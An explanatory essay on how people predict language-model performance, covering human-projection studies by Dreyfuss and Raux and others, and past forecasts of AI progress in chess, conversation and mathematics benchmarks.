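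The last row also gives a model almost no credit for making fewer errors, because each total is divided by the highest possible one. The paper doesn't report how often each model was right, but we can estimate it from the first row if we assume that people were about equally confident whether the second answer was right or wrong. On that assumption, GPT-4 answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly and Alpaca about a third. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4 would have gotten about 25 wrong and Alpaca about 66, with people 62 percent confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61 percent confident in Alpaca's. Most people making a high-stakes decision would prefer GPT-4 because it makes fewer errors.

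A reversal of this kind doesn't require an unusual competence profile either. A better model gets the first question right more often, which raises people's confidence in general, including on the questions it goes on to miss. This would happen, for example, if people were 65 percent confident after any right answer and 55 percent after any wrong one, and errors fell at random.

| | Right 75% of the time | Right 35% of the time |
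|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 55 = 62.5% | 0.35 × 65 + 0.65 × 55 = 58.5% |
| Average doubt about its errors | 0.375 | 0.415 |

The better of these invented models comes out 0.04 behind the other, three times the real gap, even though neither has any strange weak spots. A human expert would come out behind a beginner in the same way.

The calculus example is still a good argument that a more capable model can be less useful, but the test of eight models does not show that this happened with GPT-4. The test is also limited because it used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, adjusted with survey averages, and because the survey respondents judged an unnamed language model. Someone who knows they are using GPT-4 will presumably expect more from it than from Alpaca. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's ratings of language models reflect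 expectations more than performance, so a name or description could matter a lot.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey or the test with current models. Current models answer most questions of this kind correctly, so people's optimism about them would more often be justified.

#### Individual failures

In the paper's examples from Llama-2 70B, respondents who saw the model answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get a second one right, but it got the second one wrong. In one example, it calculated the share of extra income that people spend but failed at a short sum with negative numbers. In another, it answered a question about David Hume's theory of morality but gave the wrong answer when asked who had done something clearly wrong, a person who stabbed somebody or a person who took away a child's games as a punishment.

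In a third example, the model kept track of three soccer players as they swapped positions, then failed on a nearly identical problem in which two of the three positions had changed. The respondents expected the model only to repeat what it had just done, rather than inferring one ability from another, so this is a failure of reliability more than an odd combination of abilities.

### Whether people are better at judging people

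A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the human-like profile assumption. Vafa and colleagues collected 300 answers from 15 people to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects, and had language models answer such questions too. New respondents then judged pairs of questions as before, knowing that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which.

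The respondents' predictions were more accurate for people than for models. Their confident predictions that the second answer would be right came true more often when a person had given it, and so did their confident predictions that it would be wrong. A difference in overall accuracy can't explain both results, because a group that knew more chemistry would have been right more often in both cases. Respondents did not know who had answered, so they can't have applied one rule to people and another to models.

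This fits Rambachan's explanation in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) that people apply their usual way of generalizing to models whose expertise does not follow a human pattern. Rambachan adds that people may improve as they spend more time with the models. But 585 pairs of questions from two narrow subjects are too few to support a general claim well. Nearly all of the 18,972 examples concern only language models, so they do not contain this comparison. Vafa also co-wrote the later paper on potemkins, which offers one reason the comparison might come out this way: people misunderstand things in only a few ways, so a single answer from a person rules out more than a model's answer does.

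### Expecting an AI to be equally good at everything

People sometimes judge an AI differently from a person. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expected an AI's abilities to be even more closely correlated than a person's.

In January 2023, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they guessed their own score and that of a partner, whom the researchers described as either another participant or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the partners so that the AI was about as accurate as the person on each topic.

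Participants who received no feedback expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 questions per set and an AI partner to beat them by 3.0. Feedback reduced this difference, but after 16 sets, participants with a strong partner still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

To see how people thought the topics were related, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a test. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on

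ability − difficulty.

A version with a separate ability for each topic explained the guesses better than a version with only one, so participants noticed that their partner had strengths and weaknesses. But they perceived significantly higher correlations between topics for the AI than for the person, although the real correlations were similar and participants had been seeing the real scores. After the first round with a weak AI partner, for example, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics, though their first guesses for mathematics and video games had been too low.

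People generalize further when they assume stronger correlations. In the earlier two-task example, a correlation of 0.6 justified 80 percent confidence after one success, but somebody who assumed a correlation of 0.9 would be 95 percent confident. People in this experiment seem to have thought of the AI as a machine that is good or bad at answering questions in general, so their mistake was not exactly to take it for a person. They judged human partners partly by their own abilities, but did this much less with the AI. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured unevenness with the unevenness that users perceive, and these results give reason to expect users to perceive too little.

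It is less clear that the same expectation would be wrong for a real system. The researchers built the AI partner in the experiment from more than one language model, choosing for each topic the model that best matched the person's accuracy, which gave the AI human-like strengths and weaknesses. A single model that learned all four topics from the same text might well have more closely related abilities than a person, whose knowledge depends partly on interests such as video games. The participants also made their guesses only weeks after ChatGPT came out, so few of them could have had much experience with chatbots.

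#### Carrying an impression from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked what people believed about a single simulated assistant as they moved between tasks. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, ten times each and in random order. The assistant was scripted to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures. For each item, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant, then saw the right answer.

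A participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next task with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this carryover may come from participants who were optimistic about AI throughout, although the researchers' main analysis allowed for such differences. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given the strength of their earlier beliefs. Participants left more items to the assistant when they thought it was accurate.

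Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If a system that is good at one task is usually somewhat better at others, users should carry over part of what they have learned. The correct amount depends on how strongly abilities on different tasks are correlated across real systems. In this experiment it was zero because the researchers had fixed each task's accuracy separately, but participants could not have known that.

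Ten answers with feedback can leave a general impression of a system where one answer about a sitcom does not, so the carry-over need not conflict with the finding that most single answers change no belief about another question. Impressions can also spread from one system to another. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people who read about a government algorithm that had failed, for instance in allocating disability benefits, expected a different algorithm to fail too. People who read about an official's failure generalized less strongly to a second official. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI systems are all much alike. If people view language models the same way, a bad experience with one could put them off a better one.

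#### Whether strange errors put people off

If people expect a human-like pattern of competence, errors that break it, such as failures on easy tasks, might damage trust the most. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people, who watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

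More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference. They suggest that people may not mind an unfamiliar pattern as long as they can see what it is, as with a calculator, which does arithmetic very well and little else. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, followed by a summary of the results, which made the pattern unusually easy to notice.

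## How people judge a model by what humans find hard

Most users see only a few answers from a model and have to guess where else it will succeed. One obvious guide is how hard people find the task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call it *human projection* when people treat features that predict human performance, such as human difficulty, as if they also predicted a model's performance.

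### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people judge one another. In their *ability model*, the chance of success at a task depends on the person's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

chance of success = p(θ, δ).

The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. In the model, success on a hard task is also better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. The formulas for scoring standardized tests have the same properties.

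Suppose a strong student solves 98 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 percent and 10 percent. We meet one of the two, chosen at random, and see how they do on one problem.

| Result | Strong student | Weak student | Chance that this is the strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 98 ÷ 178 = 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 60 ÷ 70 = 86% |
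| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 2 ÷ 22 = 9% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 40 ÷ 130 = 31% |

Now suppose that two language models solve problems at the same rate whether humans find them easy or hard, 85 percent for the better model and 50 percent for the worse one. The chance that a model is the better one is then 85 ÷ 135 = 63 percent after any success and 15 ÷ 65 = 23 percent after any failure. Someone who judged the models by the students' table would be too impressed by a success on a hard problem (86 percent instead of 63) and too discouraged by a failure on an easy one (9 percent instead of 23). Raux describes both overreactions in an interview in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025).

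People may project only partly, so the theory includes a degree of projection, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI.

Someone with λ = 1 assumes that exactly the same things are hard for an AI as for people. The ability model also makes a separate assumption, that one number can describe everything an AI can do within a subject. This second assumption would be wrong for an AI that was good at algebra and bad at geometry, even if the user knew exactly which algebra problems were hard for it.

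### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test. The problems ranged from fourth grade to high school, and many were not available online. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong.

The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered each problem once and got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. People solved about 95 percent of the easiest tenth of the problems and 21 percent of the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT solved around 80 percent at every level of difficulty.

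The researchers then had 911 participants work through a set of problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. The researchers told neither group about the other, did not mention difficulty in the instructions, and gave a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Estimates for a person | Estimates for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
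| Average | 64% | 80% |
| Easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change for each extra point of difficulty | −0.65 points | −0.32 points |

Participants' average estimate for ChatGPT was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates explained 39 percent of the variation in people's results and 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the human result for each problem is an average over dozens of people, whereas ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer.

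The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as that for people. This could mean that participants projected only partly, or that they projected fully but thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people. Their slope for people was −0.35, nearly the same as the slope for ChatGPT. This suggests that participants treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at mathematics, although estimates mostly near 100 percent leave little room for a steep slope.

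#### Changing their minds

In a second part, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and then estimated again. The fitted slopes imply that seeing it solve a problem people find hard raised the estimate about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one, and that seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the estimate about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. For participants judging a person, these differences were about 16 and 11 points.

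These results match the directions the ability model predicts, but the result for successes has another possible explanation. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so success on another hard problem may have raised their estimate because the two problems were more alike, not because they inferred general ability. Dreyfuss and Raux mention this possibility, which would also explain why difficulty mattered less after failures. Failure on an easy problem is stronger evidence about ability, but the easy problem is less similar to the one being predicted, so the two effects would partly cancel. Repeating the experiment with easy problems to predict would help separate the effects of similarity and inferred ability.

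### Dividing work between people and an AI

Wrong expectations matter less if experience corrects them. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore consider a firm that can assign easy and hard tasks to either people or an AI, and that sees the results of the tasks it gives the AI. They prove that if the firm fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, dividing the work between people and the AI is never a stable choice, even when it would be the most profitable one.

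The success rates from their experiment can show why. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. Suppose the firm uses one of the simplest test-scoring formulas, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty.

1. The firm gives the AI only the hard problems and sees it solve 66 percent. A person who did that well on them should solve about 96 percent of the easy ones.
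2. The firm therefore gives it the easy problems too, and it solves 66 percent of those.
3. The single level of ability that best fits both results implies about 90 percent on easy problems and 42 percent on hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so the firm keeps using the AI for everything.

A firm that compared 66 with 78 percent would take the easy problems back from the AI. Using no AI is always stable for a firm that starts out pessimistic, because it never gets evidence that could change its mind. Dreyfuss and Raux also show that as an AI gradually improves, a firm that projects human difficulty onto it adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

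In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or to the AI, and saw whether each answer was right. They then chose who would do a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems.

| Final choice | Easy problems right | Hard problems right | Expected total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, the AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| The AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
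| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

Dividing the work produced the most right answers. Using the AI for everything produced only 1.2 fewer, compared with 4.3 fewer for using only people. The bonus was up to $2 for the 20 problems, or 10 cents per problem, so a participant who gave everything to the AI earned about 12 cents less than by dividing the work.

#### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto an AI that seemed less human. They introduced the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They described it to another 58 as a "black box", without any reference to humans.

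Of the people who worked with Morgan, 34 percent gave it all the work, compared with 15 percent of those who worked with the black box. The best division of work was more common with the black box, where 73 percent chose it, than with Morgan, where 55 percent did.

Some participants would have given everything to the AI even without projecting. If someone divides the 30 easy training problems evenly, the AI will get more of them right than people about one time in six, just by luck. So the 15 percent in the black-box group may not reflect any projection. The difference between the groups is more informative because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

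The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI. Before seeing its results, they estimated it would solve 75 percent of the easy problems, compared with 89 percent for Morgan. Lower expectations alone do not seem to explain why fewer people fully adopted the AI, since the difference remained at about 20 points after the researchers controlled for these first estimates.

The evidence that the description led to better decisions is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption, but the best division did not become more common. Many of those participants had apparently misjudged which problems were harder for people. The researchers then labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and ran the second sample, which produced the percentages above. The change was reasonable, but the improvement in decisions depends on 117 people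 and a design the researchers revised after seeing the first results.

Experience also corrected participants' expectations more than their final choices suggest. Participants with Morgan first estimated that it would solve 89 percent of the easy problems and 79 percent of the hard ones. After the 60 problems, their average estimates were 71 and 70 percent, so they no longer expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard. They also estimated that people would solve 72 percent of the easy problems, about the same as Morgan. Some of those who gave Morgan all the problems may have thought it made no difference who did the easy ones.

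### Misunderstandings that no person would have

People might also project features other than difficulty, such as how similar two texts seem to them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this feature in the field using Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to a stock of prepared answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

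One user asked which car seat was best, and Dewey explained where in the car to install one. Another asked the same thing in slightly different words, and Dewey discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably have given the first after mishearing the question. The researchers found five such pairs in real conversations. Parents rated the two answers in each pair about equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much less likely to make one of the misunderstandings than the other.

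The researchers then showed 905 other people, nearly all of them parents or hoping to become parents, three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers with the more reasonable misunderstandings, and half saw ones with the less reasonable misunderstandings.

| | More reasonable errors | Less reasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
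| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Confidence in Dewey fell 80 percent further after the less reasonable errors, and trust fell 75 percent further. The effect on later use is much less certain, because the percentages for later use correspond to only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

In all five pairs of useless answers, the less reasonable one also had a slightly lower average rating for usefulness, though the medians matched. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, and the researchers controlled for usefulness, so the differences probably explain little of the effect on trust.

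It's unclear whether people were wrong to react as they did. Dewey was the same chatbot in both groups, and users found most of its answers very useful, so someone who gave up on it after the baby food answer missed useful answers. But people who had seen only five answers didn't know that. A bizarre mismatch could be a sign of a poor matching system, and the study didn't test whether chatbots that make stranger errors also make more of them.

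The result also differs from Anthis and colleagues' finding that errors on simple diagrams lowered people's bids hardly any more than errors on complex ones did. Their participants saw ten results and a summary, so they had less need to guess what an error meant. A failure on a simple diagram may also seem less strange than an answer about baby food.

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interview, Raux suggests that developers training models on human ratings could account for how much each kind of mistake damages trust. This might keep people from abandoning useful systems, but it could also make errors harder to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food will immediately reject it, but for the consultants working with GPT-4, the wrong recommendation looked like competent work.

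### Predicting what a model will choose

People also project their own preferences onto models, which is a different mistake from misjudging ability. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 participants made nine economic decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot (GPT-4o) would choose on average if it had to decide for a human user. The table shows the averages for three of the decisions.

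| Decision | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

(In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.)

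To compare the decisions, He and colleagues measured where the average prediction fell between the human choice and the model's:

distance from the human choice ÷ (distance from the human choice + distance from the model's choice).

The result is 0 if people predict that the AI will choose exactly as humans do, and 1 if they predict its choice correctly. It is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 17.3) = 0.20 for the gift to a stranger, and between 0.08 and 0.20 for all nine decisions. Predictions were sometimes closer to the choices of other models, particularly smaller ones, so the size of this error depends on the model.

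Participants also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. GPT-4o received the same instructions in every case, so its average choice could not depend on who was predicting it. Participants' generosity also predicted what they expected the AI to do in a version of the decision they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers.

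People do much the same when they predict other people. In a later experiment with 300 new participants, their own choices were linked slightly more strongly, on average, to their predictions about other participants than to their predictions about the AI. But their average predictions were much more accurate for people. For example, they predicted an average gift of 24 tokens out of 100, and the real average was 20.

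Experience with AI did not seem to help. Participants who used it at least two days a week, or paid for it, were no more accurate than the others and did not clearly project their own tastes any less. But the experiment gave no feedback, and people rarely see in everyday use how much money a chatbot would give to a stranger. They might learn from seeing a model's choices, as the participants with Morgan learned from seeing its results.

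These decisions have no right answers, and giving away 49 tokens is no harder than giving away 27, so the findings do not show how people judge what a model can do. Someone could predict a model's generosity perfectly and still be wrong about which math problems it can solve.

### When human difficulty is a reasonable guide

The mathematics study shows that people use human difficulty to predict a model's success. Whether this is a mistake depends on the model and the task. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the 414 problems to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. For each extra point of human difficulty, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points and Bard's by about 0.3. Participants had expected ChatGPT's to fall by 0.32. That slope would have been almost exactly right for Bard, although their estimates would have been too high overall.

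All three models are long obsolete, and school mathematics is now a poor test of projection. GPT-4 already solved about 95 percent of the problems, and when a model solves nearly everything, its few errors can't follow human difficulty very closely. People who project human difficulty onto such a model would mostly underestimate it on the hard problems.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty predicted accuracy well on most of their five tasks. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and found that accuracy also fell as human-rated difficulty rose. The correlation was −0.52, which is strong enough to be useful but leaves many exceptions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), however, found little or no positive correlation on most sets of questions between human measures of difficulty and difficulty for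 models, which it estimated from the models' own results. Some of the human measures were indirect, such as the length of a question, so they may not capture how often people get the question wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. A new user knows a lot about what people find hard and almost nothing about what a particular model finds hard. If the user combines the two sensibly, the weight on human difficulty should be

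λ = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *h*²),

where *s* is the typical error in the user's own impression of what the model finds hard, and *h* is how far the model's difficulty typically differs from human difficulty. If *s* is 30 points and *h* is 15, then λ = 900 ÷ (900 + 225) = 0.8, so the user should rely mostly on human difficulty. Once experience has reduced *s* to 10, λ should fall to about 0.3.

A new user doesn't know *h* either. It was large for ChatGPT 3.5 on these problems, and a user couldn't have told that from a fluent answer. But a user who ignores human difficulty altogether has to learn about each kind of task separately, which takes longer and may delay the use of a helpful system.

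Checking whether human difficulty is a good guide requires data on how people do at the task, and a model's estimate is not a reliable substitute. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for students with the students' results. The exams included the SAT and the US medical licensing exam. Different models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the results, and they generally understated how hard the questions were for students.

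## Forecasts that followed the human order of difficulty

People who judge a model by what humans find hard are usually predicting its next few answers, but researchers have used the same approach to predict what machines would do decades later. Some ranked tasks by how much ability each demands of a person and expected machines to master the least demanding ones first. Others picked a task that demands a lot of ability and expected that any machine able to do it could do most of the others.

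When such a forecast fails, the comparison with people may not be to blame, because the forecaster may simply have misjudged how fast AI would progress. Suppose somebody expects machines to manage task A in 10 years and task B in 20. If A takes 40 years and B takes 80, the forecaster was wrong about speed but right about order. If B comes first, the order was wrong, whatever the dates. With *T* for the expected waiting time and *t* for the actual one, the order is wrong when

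(*T*(A) − *T*(B)) × (*t*(A) − *t*(B)) < 0.

To check whether a forecaster was wrong about the order in which machines would master tasks, we need to compare two tasks. A forecast that gives a date for one task can only reveal an error about speed, unless the forecaster also recorded what else the machine would be able to do.

### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. This was reasonable at the time. Computers were far too slow to try every line of play, as the Computer History Museum explains, so researchers looked for ways to rule out most moves without examining them. Claude Shannon suggested using human knowledge of the game, and Simon and Newell proposed rules of thumb like those people use. If a machine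 could win only by thinking like a strong player, it would presumably share some of a strong player's other abilities.

The three also treated their programs as models of people. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes a talk in which Simon described a program that proved theorems and said the researchers were using it to predict how humans would behave on the same problems.

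The published version of the talk contained a forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. The best programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. The forecast was wrong about speed, because IBM's computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, 39 years after the forecast. Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" (quoted in *The Logic Theorist and its children*), but that forecast is too vague to score.

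In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. Hofstadter thought that any program that could do so would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue did nothing of the kind. For each legal move, it considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps, then chose the move that led to the best-scoring position. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) puts its speed at up to 330 million positions a second, compared with a few dozen for Kasparov. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing after Deep Blue had lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, was struck by how little it knew about chess. As Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel,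 Escher, Bach*, pointed out, it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.)

Hofstadter was therefore wrong about which abilities go together. His forecast had no date, so the speed of progress can't explain the mistake. Davis still defended the idea behind the forecast, because Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses, and Deep Blue could not step back in this way. Deep Blue won a year later, a possibility Davis had allowed for. Davis may well be right that a reasoner who can step back is more adaptable, but that doesn't help predict who will win at chess.

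Other researchers were more cautious about what chess required. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wrote that it takes "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others" (quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). Even Newell, who had co-written the 1958 claim, later described game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis as separate strands, each with its own line of improving programs, in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983).

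After 1997, people stopped treating chess mastery as a pinnacle of intellect, a change that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite as evidence that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting standard. Hofstadter later said in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Anyone who had expected a chess champion to have many other abilities was right to drop that expectation once a champion without them existed, even if doing so can look like moving the goalposts.

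### Moravec's paradox

By the 1980s, some roboticists thought the order of difficulty for computers was closer to the reverse of the human one. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University gave the best-known version of this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation became known as *Moravec's paradox*.

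Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given us large, efficient brain systems for both. We use these systems without effort, so seeing and moving seem simple. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems hard mainly because we are not yet good at it.

The sizes of nervous systems give some idea of how much work perception takes. *Robots That Rove*, a 1985 article in Moravec's archive, puts slugs and worms at about a thousand neurons and the smartest insects at a million, but estimates that vision with images needs a billion, a thousand times as many as those insects have in total. Moravec later judged that the personal computers of 1999 matched an insect and were a million times too weak to do the work of a human brain. Closing a millionfold gap takes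 about twenty doublings, so Moravec expected it to take two or three decades.

Newell had already called this view a "myth" in the 1983 history. The choice of examples was also biased. Researchers remember tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, because those are surprising. They overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting the stock market. A fair test would use tasks chosen without regard to how machines did on them.

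Later events partly test Moravec's claim that older abilities are harder to automate. If he was right, machines should have mastered chess before conversation, and conversation before seeing and moving. Chess did come first. In November 2026, misread pictures still caused most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, though the same generation of models could converse about almost anything. But programs could caption photographs several years before any could hold a fluent conversation. Moravec's order was more accurate than the human one for chess, but it is too coarse for predicting when each part of perception will be automated.

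### What came with fluent conversation

In 1637, René Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. He thought this required reason, which he considered a universal tool that works in every situation. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person by typed messages. He liked this method because the questions could cover almost any field of human endeavor, and his examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer he imagined for 34,957 + 70,764 is 100 too low, the sort of slip a person might make. Later researchers called language understanding "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving the rest of AI.

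These claims differ slightly. Descartes thought that ordinary conversation required general reason, whereas Turing's test requires broad ability because the interrogator can ask about anything. A perfectly fluent machine could still fail if the interrogator knew what to ask.

Davis's review also contains a forecast about language. Davis compared two works by Eugene Charniak: a 1974 thesis on how knowledge and inference help us understand children's stories, and a 1993 book on extracting statistical patterns from large collections of text. Davis found the book valuable but narrow, and expected the thesis to be more influential in the long run. Language models came from the statistical approach. Davis may still have been right that understanding stories takes knowledge and inference, but was wrong about how machines would get them, since a network trained to predict text can pick up some of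 both.

Models that learned to converse fluently had a wider range of other abilities than chess engines did. They could also write programs and pass the bar exam, probably because people have written down so much code and law. But they could not reliably do other things that a fluent person can do. GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme and then broke it, chatbots that recognized an illness from a full description often failed to get that description from a patient, and several models miscounted the letters in a word.

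The expectation that conversation would bring everything else was therefore partly right. It concerned which abilities go together, so faster or slower progress would not have changed the result. Turing separately guessed that in about fifty years a machine would have a fair chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes, but fluent chatbots took more than seventy.

Scene Wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that people have been surprised "again and again" by how much AI can do without general intelligence. This fits chess well, but it leaves out the times when people expected too much of AI, as Simon and Newell did.

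### Recorded forecasts for mathematics

The evidence on mathematics is better because forecasters gave probabilities and dates. MATH is a benchmark of problems from high school mathematics contests, and in August 2021 the best model solved 6.9 percent of them. A research group at Berkeley then paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, as Steinhardt describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The first results came in on June 30, 2022.

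| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 52 percent in mid-2025, so the result came nearly three years early. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected that much, partly because most people would score below 50 percent. This is a documented case of someone using human difficulty as a guide, though the low starting score alone was a good reason for doubt.

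Scores on mathematics and exam questions rose faster than forecast, while scores on the altered images, which people find easy, rose more slowly. This doesn't look like a uniform error about speed, which would have put all four scores on the same side of their forecasts. However, the image score missed its forecast by only about 4 points, and MATH had far more room to rise than the others.

The next forecasts suggest that the main problem had been misjudging the speed of progress. In July 2022, after that surprise, Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus each predicted the best MATH score for June 2023. The actual score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, close to the middle. The paid forecasters' new range also included the MATH result, though they underestimated MMLU again. Progress did not slow down afterward. By January 1, 2025, the date Barnett (2021)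 had asked Metaculus about in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, the best score was 94.8 percent.

A larger tournament in 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

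| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, in July 2025. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors. Even if a single breakthrough would have produced all four outcomes, their forecasts implied at most a 2.3 percent chance of all four happening, because that was the lowest probability they gave to any one of them.

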